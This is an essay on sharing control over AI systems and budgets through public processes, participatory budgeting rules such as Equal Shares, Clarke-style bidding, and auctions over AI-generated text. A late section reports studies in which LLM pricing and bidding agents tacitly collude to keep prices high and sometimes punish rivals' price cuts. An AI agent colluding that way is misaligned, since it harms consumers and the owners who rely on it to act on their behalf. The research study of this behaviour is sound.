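Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much power a provider has handed over. They modelled it on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **L0:** The provider decides alone.
- **L1:** A public process informs the provider, which interprets the results as it likes.
- **L2:** The process produces a finished decision. The provider must carry it out unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria that it set beforehand.
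- **L3:** The decision binds the provider, which has no veto.
- **L4:** The provider also commits to starting a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs.
- **L5:** The public also decides when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board's case decisions at L4 and both its policy advice and Anthropic's public constitution at L1. The other levels in this table come from applying their definitions to each system's rules.

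| System | Level | What the provider kept |
|---|---|---|
| Compound's token votes | L5 on paper | Keyholders could change the software |
| Oversight Board, individual cases | L4 | Control of the general rules |
| Community Notes on X | L4, for showing notes only | Control of the scoring method |
| Facebook's votes | L4 above the quorum, L1 below it | The power to end voting |
| Oversight Board, policy advice | L1 | The final decision |

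Facebook's votes never got above L1 because none met the quorum. The levels measure only how much power has shifted, so Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. They define a democratic process as requiring some kind of equality among participants. Compound lacks this because votes go to whoever holds the tokens. They also note that Meta didn't design the Oversight Board to represent users.

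Compound has the highest level in the table, and it was also the case where a binding result most needed to be reversed. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level before a process is good enough, because the provider may then have to carry out a badly made decision.

None of these systems is at L2, though it would have suited Facebook and Compound. Facebook could have let the December 2012 vote take effect unless it met a ground for a veto that the company had already published, such as a random survey in which most users disagreed with the voters. Compound could have openly given its keyholders the power to veto payments that benefit the people proposing them, and wouldn't have needed to threaten anyone. OpenAI could likewise adopt public proposals for its Model Spec unless they met a published ground for a veto. It might well still have refused to allow more political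 content tailored to individuals, but it would have had to state its ground for refusing before it saw what people wanted.

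## Participatory budgeting: dividing a fixed budget by vote

In participatory budgeting, residents propose ways to spend part of a public budget and then vote on the proposals. Porto Alegre, Brazil, began the practice in 1989 to move money from rich neighbourhoods to poor ones, and residents there debated major spending on sewers, schools and health care. McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, describes the European versions as more modest. They mostly pay for one-off projects and involve much less debate. Since 2019, Polish law has required cities to carry out the projects that residents choose.

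### From proposal to delivery

A typical European city follows four steps:

1. Residents submit ideas.
2. Officials decide which ideas are eligible.
3. Residents vote on the eligible ones.
4. The city carries out the winners.

Officials have the most influence before the vote. South Dublin's council sets aside €300,000 a year, about 1 per cent of the local area's budget, and accepts only new projects that it can finish within a year. Residents have submitted 1,125 ideas since 2017. Officials put 126 of them, about one in nine, on the ballot, and voters chose 62. Many of the excluded ideas were probably duplicates or outside the council's powers. But a council that disliked a project would find it easier to rule it ineligible than to campaign against it.

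Warsaw limits this power by publishing its assessment of every proposal, along with a price list for common items. Even so, small local groups told McDonough that some eligibility decisions looked inconsistent. They also complained that projects near the end of the ballot stand little chance, because voters seldom click through several pages. The city could fix this by showing each voter the projects in a random order.

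Some winning projects in South Dublin took several years to deliver, and council staff thought these delays damaged the trust that the scheme was supposed to build.

### The greedy rule and the Method of Equal Shares

Most cities use what researchers call the greedy rule, which takes projects in order of popularity and funds each one that still fits in the remaining budget. In 2020, Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares, which instead gives each voter control of an equal part of the money.

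Suppose ten users of a shared AI system have 100 units of computing time to divide among three proposed services.

| Service | Cost | Supporters | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Users 1 to 6 | Funded | Funded |
| B | 50 | Users 1 to 6 | Funded | Not funded |
| C | 40 | Users 7 to 10 | Not funded | Funded |

Under the greedy rule, A and B have six votes each and use up the whole budget. Four users in ten get nothing.

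Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, set out how Equal Shares works. In its most common form, the steps are:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. Here each user gets 10 units, which only the rule can spend.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough left between them to cover the cost.
3. Fund the one that takes the smallest fraction of its cost from any single supporter, and charge its supporters.
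4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

If supporter *i* has *b*ᵢ units left, the fraction *q* for a project is the solution to

Σ min(*b*ᵢ, *q* × cost) = cost

where the sum runs over the project's supporters. Anyone who can't pay the full fraction pays whatever they have. For A, *q* is 1/6, so each of its six supporters pays 8.33 units. B has the same *q*, and a fixed tie-breaking order puts A first. The six then have 10 units left between them, far too little for B. C's four supporters pay their full 10 units each. The users who make up 40 per cent of the group have decided how to spend 40 per cent of the budget.

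### Spending what is left over

In this example, Equal Shares spends 90 of the 100 units. The remaining 10 belong to B's supporters, but B costs 50. No rule could fund B alongside A and C, because the three together cost 140.

Sometimes money stays unspent even though it would cover another project. Suppose three of C's supporters also want a service D that costs 10. They have already spent everything on C, so they can't pay for D, although 10 units of the budget remain.

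Cities handle this with a completion rule. The usual one, Add1, raises everyone's starting share by one unit and reruns the count, repeating until no further project fits or the next increase would take spending over the real budget. With 14 units each, C's supporters have 4 left after paying for C, and three of them can buy D. Services A, C and D then use all 100 units.

In practice, much of the spending depends on the completion rule. In simulations on Polish elections, Faliszewski and colleagues found that Equal Shares alone spent only 32 per cent of the budget when a whole city voted together, and 50 per cent when districts voted separately. Adding the completion rule Add1 raised these figures to 98 and 88 per cent.

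The drawback is that shares are no longer strictly equal. In the Polish town of Wieliczka, Add1 raised each voter's share from 151 to 313 złoty. This created about 2.06 million złoty of spending power for a budget of 1 million, so more than half of the spending power was never used, and some voters used much more of their share than others.

### What happened in Wieliczka and Aarau

Wieliczka was the first place to use Equal Shares, in April 2023, for a budget reserved for environmental projects. The Swiss city of Aarau followed in June.

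| | Wieliczka | Aarau |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 million złoty | 50,000 Swiss francs |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 |
| Ballot | Approve any number of projects | Divide 10 points among at least 3 projects |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 |
| Winners under Equal Shares | 30 | 17 |
| Winners if the city had used the greedy rule | 23 | 7 |

The share of voters who got nothing they had voted for is a better measure than the number of winning projects, since any rule that prefers cheap projects will produce more winners. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, put this share at 18 per cent under Equal Shares and 28 per cent under the greedy rule. In Aarau, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, Equal Shares funded projects in every district, while the greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and ones in the central district.

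Some popular projects lost as a result. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project in Aarau, with support from a third of voters. It lost because it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget, which was more than its supporters could afford.

People who helped develop or introduce the method wrote most of these evaluations. They also applied the greedy rule to ballots cast under Equal Shares, but voters and proposers might have behaved differently under another rule.

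Larger simulations have the opposite problem, because they apply Equal Shares to ballots that people cast under the greedy rule, but their results are similar. Many use Pabulib, an open collection of participatory budgeting data that now holds 1,987 datasets and about 8.5 million vote records. Faliszewski and colleagues used its data for citywide elections in Warsaw and found that Equal Shares would have cut the share of voters with no winning project from 16 to 6 per cent, but the amount spent on projects that the average voter supported would have fallen by 13 per cent. In one Warsaw district in 2020, education projects attracted 33 per cent of the votes. The greedy rule gave them 5 per cent of the money, and Equal Shares would have given them 26 per cent. Nelissen's *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared the rules on 35 elections and also found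 Equal Shares fairer, with slightly lower total satisfaction.

In *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) tested 345 past elections and found that switching to Equal Shares tended to reduce the share of money going to public space, green areas and transport, and increase the share going to welfare, education and culture.

Equal Shares can also leave most voters with nothing when one project is very large. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze. In 2020, 403 voters there wanted better sports facilities, which would cost the entire budget, and 11 wanted a plant sculpture that cost 2 per cent of it. Equal Shares would have funded the sculpture, because 11 voters' shares could pay for it. The remaining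 budget would then have been too small for the sports facilities, and 97 per cent of voters would have got nothing.

A city can avoid this by comparing the result with the greedy one and adopting whichever more voters prefer according to their ballots. It can also limit how much each project can cost. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no clear case of the problem in elections where every project cost less than 30 per cent of the budget. They also propose a version of Equal Shares that lets supporters overspend by a limited amount.

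### How voters can gain by hiding their support

Under Equal Shares, voters help pay for every winning project they approve. They can therefore gain by not approving a project they like but expect to win without their vote, and saving their share for something else. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) points out that some losing projects would have won if their supporters had not approved other projects.

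In Wieliczka, a "green lesson" project in the village of Mietniów cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 49,998 left when its turn came. About half of them had also approved a larger, more popular scheme to restore green areas. The figures that Flis and colleagues published imply that each of these people had paid about 200 złoty towards that scheme. If one of them had left it off their ballot, both projects would probably have won.

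Nobody could have known this before the vote, and the tactic fails if too many people try it, because a project that everyone expected to win then loses. Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project. Some may have been saving their shares, but many probably came just to support a neighbour's proposal.

Like most voting rules, the greedy rule isn't strategyproof. A voter who approves a second choice as well as a favourite may help the second choice overtake the favourite and use up the money.

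### How proposers can ask for too much

*Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) studies proposers who want as much money as they can get without losing. It looks for equilibria, sets of prices at which no proposer could do better by changing only their own. Under the greedy rule, the proposer of the most popular project asks for the whole budget in every equilibrium and gets it. Proposers of small projects also have a reason to bundle them, for example by combining improvements to three neighbourhoods into one project.

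Equal Shares limits a project's request to its supporters' combined shares. In the example with ten users, the proposer of service A could request all 100 units under the greedy rule, assuming A wins the tie with B. Under Equal Shares without completion, the proposer could still raise the request from 50 units and win, but only up to 60.

The same pattern appeared in data from a Warsaw district and part of Amsterdam. Under the greedy rule, the most popular projects could have cost far more and still won, while most of the others would have won only if they had cost almost nothing. Under Equal Shares, several of the most popular projects could also have cost much more and still won.

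The model assumes that proposers know exactly how everyone will vote and that voters ignore prices. Its proposers also use the extra money to build something bigger or better, so the results are more about ambitious projects than fraud. Aarau's experience suggests that real proposers may respond differently. The city told them that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, and the average proposal took 14 per cent of the budget. According to Pournaras and colleagues, that was about half the share of a typical project in earlier elections under the greedy rule. Other differences between the cities may explain part of the gap.

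### Adding or removing a rival

People can also change the result by changing which projects are on the ballot. Suppose somebody adds a service E, which costs 20 units and which all ten users like, to the original A, B and C. Paying for E leaves C's four supporters with too little for C. Add1 can raise the starting shares to 11 units, but C's supporters would then have 36 units between them after paying for E, which is still too little. At 12 units each they could afford C, but E, A and C together would cost 110, more than the budget. Equal Shares therefore funds E and A, drops C and leaves 30 units unspent. Someone who wanted C to lose could propose E without lying, and an official who wanted C to win could rule E ineligible.

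Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to work out which projects to add or remove to change the result, in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*. Under Equal Shares the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Under the greedy rule it is easy when costs are small whole numbers. They mainly use removal to measure how close a losing project came, by counting how many rivals would have had to drop out for it to win.

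The difficulty offers little protection in a small election. Aarau had 33 projects, so someone who knew all the votes could test removing each project and each pair of projects with fewer than 600 recounts. Officials normally finish vetting projects before anyone votes, which is a better protection.

### Patronage and capture

Politicians can keep control of a participatory budget without manipulating the count. *Summary of “Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?”*, by Calabrese, Williams and Gupta, describes their study of New York City, published in *Administration & Society* in 2020. Council members there can let residents allocate some of the money the members control. Districts that did so funded more building projects than other districts, but the projects were smaller on average. Calabrese and colleagues call this "consistent with (but not exclusive to)" patronage, in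 which politicians spread favours widely to win support. They also offer an innocent explanation. Members typically put only about $1 million into the process, so each project has to be small if residents want several.

A reply published by bpb, Germany's civic education agency, suggests that officials may simply have been responding to what residents wanted. Small projects are therefore weak evidence of patronage. Findings also differ on whether residents changed the priorities. Calabrese and colleagues found no shift between categories such as parks and health, while Public Agenda's *Shifting Priorities* compared council members' spending before and after they adopted the process and found a larger share going to schools, street improvements and public housing. There is less doubt that council members kept the final say over the money.

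There is much stronger evidence of capture in Medellín, Colombia, where residents decide how to spend up to 5 per cent of the city's budget. *Designing for inclusion and designing for exclusion* (2023) draws on 70 interviews and 7 focus groups about the process between 2004 and 2017. A community leader who monitored the spending said that some people had taken over the money, that armed groups had captured part of it, and that someone in one district had been killed for checking how it was spent. Other participants complained of closed groups of leaders who kept themselves in power. Few residents took part or knew how the process worked, which made it easier to control.

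Medellín added online voting in 2017. That November, several participants in one district said that people had bought SIM cards to vote several times. This is testimony, not an official finding, and nobody gave a number of false votes, but it suggests a weakness in any system that counts each phone number as one person.

In Warsaw, the concern is that some residents take part much more than others. McDonough cites an evaluation of one year's vote, which found that people with higher education submitted 88 per cent of the projects and cast 78 per cent of the votes. Many people in a capital city have degrees, so the imbalance is smaller than these figures suggest. Some local politicians also worried that others were using the budget to get small popular projects built and take the credit. McDonough interviewed people in Dublin and Warsaw but couldn't find enough participants in Marseille, so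 the study uses that city only as a brief illustration. With so few interviews, the study is better at identifying possible problems than at showing how common they are.

### When an AI divides the budget every month

The imaginary town could use Equal Shares to divide its monthly 100 units of computing time. If all 10,000 residents voted, the quarter who depend on the buses would control 25 units between them. If they agreed on a bus service that needed no more than 25 units, the same majority could no longer leave them with nothing every month.

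Computing time is also easier to divide than a playground. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues describe a fractional version of Equal Shares that can fund part of a project. In the example with ten users, the supporters of A and B would spend their last 10 units on a fifth of B, leaving no units unspent. Partial funding might work for tutoring, where fewer units could mean shorter sessions, but it would be dangerous for flood forecasts if a model running on a fifth of its computing time gave no useful warning. Before the vote, the council should set aside the minimum that the forecasts need, which would also prevent a repeat of the Helenka problem.

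Repeating the vote every month makes manipulation easier. After a few rounds, residents would know which services always win comfortably and could stop approving them. Last month's votes would also help people decide which rival services to propose or rule out. The council can't withhold all of this information, because people need enough detail to check the count, but it could make rival proposals less useful by closing the list of services well before each vote.

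Inflated costs may be easier to catch than in city budgets, because a computer can record how much time each service uses. If the tutoring service's operators request 40 units after using 22 last month, the council can ask why. The operators might then waste units to defend their allocation, so the council should also check what the service achieved with the units it used.

Low turnout is a more serious problem, because Equal Shares divides the budget among the people who vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) gives Aarau's electorate as 14,310, so turnout there was about 12 per cent. At that rate the town would have 1,200 voters, and an insurance company that persuaded 300 people to vote for extra flood forecasts would control 25 units. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest giving larger starting shares to voters from districts with low turnout, which would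 help if the organised group came mostly from one part of town.

The town could also leave the decision to a smaller group that has time to study it. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes 38 residents who discussed 121 cultural proposals and then used a version of Equal Shares to divide 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of those proposals. A panel like that could set the main allocation once or twice a year, with monthly votes on the remainder.

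If the town's AI also drafted the list of services and estimated their costs, it would have the same power as officials in South Dublin, where most ideas never reach a vote. An engineer outside the AI's control should check the estimates. Residents who collect, say, 200 signatures should be able to put a service on the ballot, unless it is excluded by a rule the council published beforehand.

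## Bidding: paying for influence over a shared decision

Under majority rule, 51 people who barely care can overrule 49 who care a great deal. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock call this a serious defect. They argue that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could both be happier if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange for their vote. Bidding allows such trades, because a bid shows how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

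### Why an ordinary auction fails

Unlike a losing bidder for a painting, someone who bids too little for a shared good still gets it if other people pay enough.

Suppose Ida, Jon and Kay share an AI system and could add a better forecasting model for £90. The model is worth £60 to Ida, £20 to Jon and £25 to Kay, or £105 in total, so buying it would leave them £15 better off as a group. They each write down an offer, and if the offers reach £90, they pay what they wrote. Jon guesses that Ida and Kay will offer their full £85, so he offers £5. But Ida and Kay are also guessing what the others will offer. If Ida offers £50 and Kay £15, the total is only £70, and they don't get the model.

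Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. It gets worse as the group grows. Among the imaginary town's 10,000 residents, one person's £5 would almost never decide whether a purchase went ahead, so each resident saves money by offering nothing. If residents are asked for valuations but nobody is charged, they can overstate them instead. Ida could claim that the model was worth £1,000 to her.

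### The Clarke payment

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke published a way round both problems. Theodore Groves found a similar one independently, and William Vickrey had used the same idea for private goods in 1961, so the general method is known as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, set out to explain it clearly, and cheerfully admitted that the tax at its centre was "bizarre". It works like this:

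1. The group fixes everyone's share of the cost in advance. Here each person would pay £30.
2. Each person reports a net value, which is what the project is worth to them minus their share.
3. The project goes ahead if the net values add up to more than zero.
4. The group repeats the sum without each person in turn. Anyone whose report changed the decision pays an extra charge, equal to the net loss that the change caused the others.

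| | Worth | Net value | Total for the other two | Decision without this person | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | £60 | +£30 | −£15 | Don't buy | £15 |
| Jon | £20 | −£10 | +£25 | Buy | £0 |
| Kay | £25 | −£5 | +£20 | Buy | £0 |

The net values add up to +£15, so the group buys the model. Only Ida changed the outcome. She pays £15, the amount that Jon and Kay lose between them, and is still £15 better off.

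The size of Ida's payment doesn't depend on her own report. Given the other two reports, she can have no model at no charge or the model for £15 on top of her share. She should take the model, because it is worth £30 to her after her share. She gets it at the same price if she reports any value above £15, but loses it if she reports less. If the model's net value to her were only £10, exaggerating enough to get it would make her pay £15 for it. Jon could stop the purchase by reporting a loss of more than £25, but he would then pay £25 to avoid a loss of £10. Nobody can do better by lying than by being honest, whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order, whereas under this rule everyone prefers to pay less.

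The method also copes with more than two options. Tideman and Tullock give an example in which three voters' preferences run in the same circle as those of Ann, Ben and Cat, the delegates whose chair could fix the result by choosing the order of the votes. With Tideman and Tullock's dollar values, the delegates' reports would be:

| | Floods | Buses | Tutoring | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
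| Ann | $50 | $20 | $0 | $30 |
| Ben | $0 | $60 | $20 | $0 |
| Cat | $40 | $0 | $50 | $30 |
| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 | |

The flood-heavy plan wins because it has the highest total, and a chair can't manipulate the result through the order of voting because there isn't one. Without Ann, tutoring would have beaten the flood-heavy plan by $70 to $40, so she pays the $30 difference.

### How two people can cheat it

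Suppose Jon and Kay agree to report −£100 each. The total is then −£170 and the purchase fails. Without Jon's report the total would still be −£70, so his report doesn't change the outcome and he pays nothing. The same is true of Kay. Jon saves £10 and Kay saves £5, while Ida loses the £15 she would have gained after her Clarke payment. If Jon had exaggerated alone, he would have paid £25.

Two people who want a project can also force it through without making a Clarke payment if each reports an enormous benefit. One person with two accounts could do the same alone. Tideman and Tullock conceded that well-designed coalitions could exploit their process, but thought this was true of every other method of social choice.

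People may need to communicate before they can collude. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) had groups use Clarke's rule in a laboratory. Participants knew one another's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, but there was little collusion until members of a subgroup could communicate. This need to communicate may do little to prevent collusion among users of a shared AI system if they can all join the same chat group.

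Collusion is a much less serious problem in auctions of separate items. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that colluders in such a VCG auction don't win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and that they do substantial damage only when the coalition is large. By contrast, two bidders who lie can overturn a shared decision for everyone.

A newer mechanism, described in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026), does resist collusion but has drawbacks. It takes reports one at a time. If a report raises what another participant can expect to gain, that participant pays the reporter the difference, and if it lowers the expected gain, the reporter pays the participant the difference.

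In Csóka's example, a project would bring each of three people either a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, with equal probability. If the project goes ahead only when total gains exceed total losses, the average total gain is 9. The rule guarantees every honest participant an average of 3, whatever the others do. Two colluders facing an honest third person therefore can't average more than 6 between them, the same as they would get by telling the truth. However, the designer has to know beforehand how likely each person is to hold each view. If a council had to estimate this for 10,000 residents, whoever made the estimates would gain a new kind of influence.

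### What happens to the money

Nobody in the group can safely receive Ida's £15. If Jon and Kay split it, each gets £7.50, but Jon could raise his share to £14.50 by reporting a loss of £24 instead of £10. The purchase would still go ahead, and Ida would pay £29. Tideman and Tullock say that the money must be wasted or go to people who didn't vote. They add that an equal split would do little harm with more than about 100 voters, because one person seldom changes the outcome and there is usually nothing to share. As Csóka notes, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule can in general combine efficient decisions, truthful reporting as everyone's best strategy, and payments that exactly balance.

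Clarke's rule can also charge people when the group buys nothing. If the model were worth only £2 to Jon, his net value would be −£28 and the total −£3. The group wouldn't buy it, and Jon would owe £25 for blocking the purchase. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced. Fryxell proposes a strategyproof version that meets this condition and comes close to balancing its budget in a large population. This version assumes a government's power to tax, which a chatbot company doesn't have.

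There is little evidence of how bidding works in practice. In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, Tideman (1983) tried Clarke's method with real groups of 10 to 60 people, who found it rather slow but not difficult. Its results differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases, and Tideman estimated the efficiency gain at 2.25 per cent. Many participants liked being able to show how much they cared, while others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl conclude that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical.

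### When some bidders are richer

Suppose ten units of the town's computing time could go to flood forecasts or buses. An insurance company would pay £50,000 for the forecasts, and 2,500 bus riders would each pay £15 for the buses, or £37,500 altogether. Under Clarke's rule the forecasts win and the company pays £37,500. The riders receive none of it, because people who expected compensation would exaggerate their losses.

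Nobody has lied or colluded here. The rule measures willingness to pay, and £15 may be a larger sacrifice for a hospital cleaner than £50,000 is for an insurer. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports work since 2021 showing that when money matters more to some participants than to others, the best mechanism may include rationing instead of relying on price alone.

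The usual reply is to give everyone an equal budget of artificial credits to bid with. Business schools allocate places on popular courses in a similar way. Credits also solve the problem of Ida's £15, since the provider can cancel the credits people spend.

But the proof that honesty is best depends on money being useful elsewhere. Suppose Ida, Jon and Kay made the same reports in credits, and Jon had 100 credits that expired that night. He could report −100, stop the purchase and spend 25 credits he had no other use for. If credits last for a year, a bid also depends on which later decisions the bidder guesses will matter to them. Csóka mentions a mechanism without money whose average error shrinks over a long series of decisions, so repetition can partly make up for the lack of money, but only if the same people keep taking part.

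Credits also can't show the council who cares more overall, only how each person ranks the issues. A resident who depends on the buses gets 100 credits, and so does a neighbour who hardly uses any of the services and spends all 100 on a whim. People who think those with more at stake should have more say will see this as a loss. Finally, credits stay equal only while nobody sells them, and they can't be used to pay a £90 bill.

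*Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces the ideas behind quadratic voting from Vickrey and Clarke through a scheme by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, in which voters spread influence points over several issues. Some participants in the Inclusive.AI experiments used quadratic voting.

### Pledges with a target

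Crowdfunding sites use a simpler method, which economists call a provision-point mechanism. People pledge money towards a target. If the pledges reach it, the project goes ahead; otherwise, everyone gets a refund.

The refund removes the fear of paying for something that never happens. It also makes each pledge matter when the total is close to the target. If Ida pledges £50, Jon £17 and Kay £23, they reach exactly £90, and anyone who cut their pledge by £1 would lose the model. But it is also stable for nobody to pledge, because none of them would pay the full £90 and so none gains by pledging alone.

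In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying people a bonus, on top of the refund, if the target isn't met. Suppose the bonus is 10 per cent of each pledge. If nobody else pledges, Ida can now pledge £50 and collect £5 when the purchase fails, so doing nothing is no longer her best plan. As long as the total is more than a penny short of £90, somebody can earn a larger bonus by pledging more. Once it is a penny short, the three of them would collect about £9 in bonuses if the purchase failed, but would gain £15 from the model if it went ahead. At least one of them would do better to add the penny, so the purchase goes ahead and the provider never has to pay the bonus.

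That argument assumes the three know one another's valuations. In practice the provider would sometimes have to pay the bonus, and people might pledge to projects they expected to fail. Too large a bonus could also make people want a project to fail. At 20 per cent, the bonus would be about £18 if pledges fell just short, and all three might prefer that to the model.

Pledges work for additions, such as buying the town ten more units of computing time. They don't work for moving ten units from tutoring to forecasts, because parents would have no way to pledge against it. Pledges also don't settle how much each person pays. Ida, Jon and Kay could also reach £90 with £59, £10 and £21, and a stubborn Jon might refuse to pay more than his £10.

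### Auctions over what an AI writes

An AI system's answer can itself be the thing people bid for. In the token auction that Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed, each bidder brings a language model trained to write what the bidder wants. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step:

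1. Every bidder's model gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. The auction averages these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids.
3. It draws the next token from the average, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose one bidder offers three times as much as the other. If the higher bidder's model gives the word "beach" a probability of 60 per cent and the other's gives it 20 per cent, the weighted average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 per cent. Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an imaginary resort and an imaginary airline. As one side's share of the bids rose, the text shifted smoothly from mainly promoting one advertiser to mainly promoting the other, and in between it advertised both.

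"Mechanism Design for Large Language Models" describes an auction meant to ensure that a higher payment always brings the text closer to what the bidder wants. The paper proves that this kind of guarantee requires a mixing rule under which raising a bid never moves the result away from the bidder's preferred probabilities. Simple averaging of the probabilities meets this condition, but averaging their logarithms doesn't. A rule that meets it also allows a version of Vickrey's second-price payment. However, the auction assumes that the models reflect the bidders' real preferences, so it gives no protection against a model trained to exaggerate them.

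An advertisement can mention both a hotel and a flight, but a rule usually can't combine half of each side's version. If one group's model would answer "yes" and another's would answer "no", averaging them makes the chatbot's first word a lottery, and both models then have to continue from whichever word is drawn.

Later work has tried to protect readers. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, start from a reference model that represents what the platform would have written without the bids, and charge bidders more the more they bias the answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) also uses a reference model, and lets each segment of an answer appear without an advertisement. Alibaba employees developed another such auction in *LLM-Auction* (2025), and *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the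 approach to images.

In all these designs, the bidders are advertisers and the users are the audience. A provider could instead let groups of users bid, with the reference model representing everyone who didn't bid. The provider would still choose the reference model, and would therefore decide how biased an answer could be before anyone had to pay for it.

### When AI agents do the bidding

Few residents would want to work out a net value for every decision, so many would leave it to an AI agent. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models as bidders in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and the models underbid by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. When the price rose step by step and a model only had to say whether to stay in, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In *LLM Bidders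 Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a model that reasons at length before answering made almost perfect bids, so this problem is probably disappearing.

A skilful agent may still bid for something its owner doesn't want. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a language model's preferences shift with its prompt, and proves that for some prompts, reporting those preferences truthfully under VCG is worse than misreporting them. VCG acts on the preferences the agent reports, and a badly chosen prompt can make these differ from the owner's.

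Collusion is a bigger worry. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of AI agents set prices for competing firms. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under normal competition and 1.92 for a monopoly.

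They also ran auctions in which two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. Competition should drive the profit to about zero. The agents kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 per cent when the reminder was that higher bids win more often. So one innocent-looking sentence in a popular agent's default settings could change the result for everyone who used it.

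High prices don't prove that agents are colluding. A cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who undercuts them, so Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. The others mostly followed fixed habits regardless of what their rival did. Some small models that Tran and Yu trained against a cheating rival learned to match its cuts, which enforced high prices. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found both tacit collusion and high prices caused by the structure of the grid.

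If the agents only have bad habits, they need better instructions, but a real cartel has to be broken up. Variety among the agents seems to help. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high. Differences between agents weakened this collusion, although a difference in model size alone did little.

These agents were competing over prices or separate items, not voting on a shared good. Clarke's rule may be easier for them to exploit, because Jon and Kay's trick takes one round and works without punishing anyone who defects. The people in Feri and colleagues' laboratory had to talk before they managed it, but thousands of copies of one agent might not need to, since they all reason alike. A provider could use Tran and Yu's method to rerun a vote with one agent's earlier bids altered and see whether the other agents' bids depended on them.

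### Should influence over common rules be for sale?

Even a perfect auction would face a moral objection. A rule binds everyone, including people who couldn't afford to bid on it, and Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that they would be subject to the will of those who could. Compound's members bought and sold votes openly, but the Golden Boys' victory still didn't look legitimate to those who lost. Buchanan and Tullock's trade between a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter sounds harmless because both agree to it, whereas the losers under Clarke's rule haven't agreed to any trade and get nothing in return.

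Defenders of bidding can answer that it was meant only for some decisions. Zeckhauser's *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* opens with the familiar division in which voting settles "political" decisions and markets settle "economic" ones. On this view, residents could bid over whether ten spare units go to forecasts or buses, since either answer is acceptable and the question is who would benefit more, but they shouldn't bid over whether the town's AI may read their messages, because a person's claim to privacy is no weaker when someone else would pay a lot to override it. Tideman and Tullock accepted a limit of this kind. They imagined voters using the bidding process they had proposed to turn one person's house into a park, and expected people to adopt constitutional rules against this, such as a requirement to pay the owner reasonable compensation.

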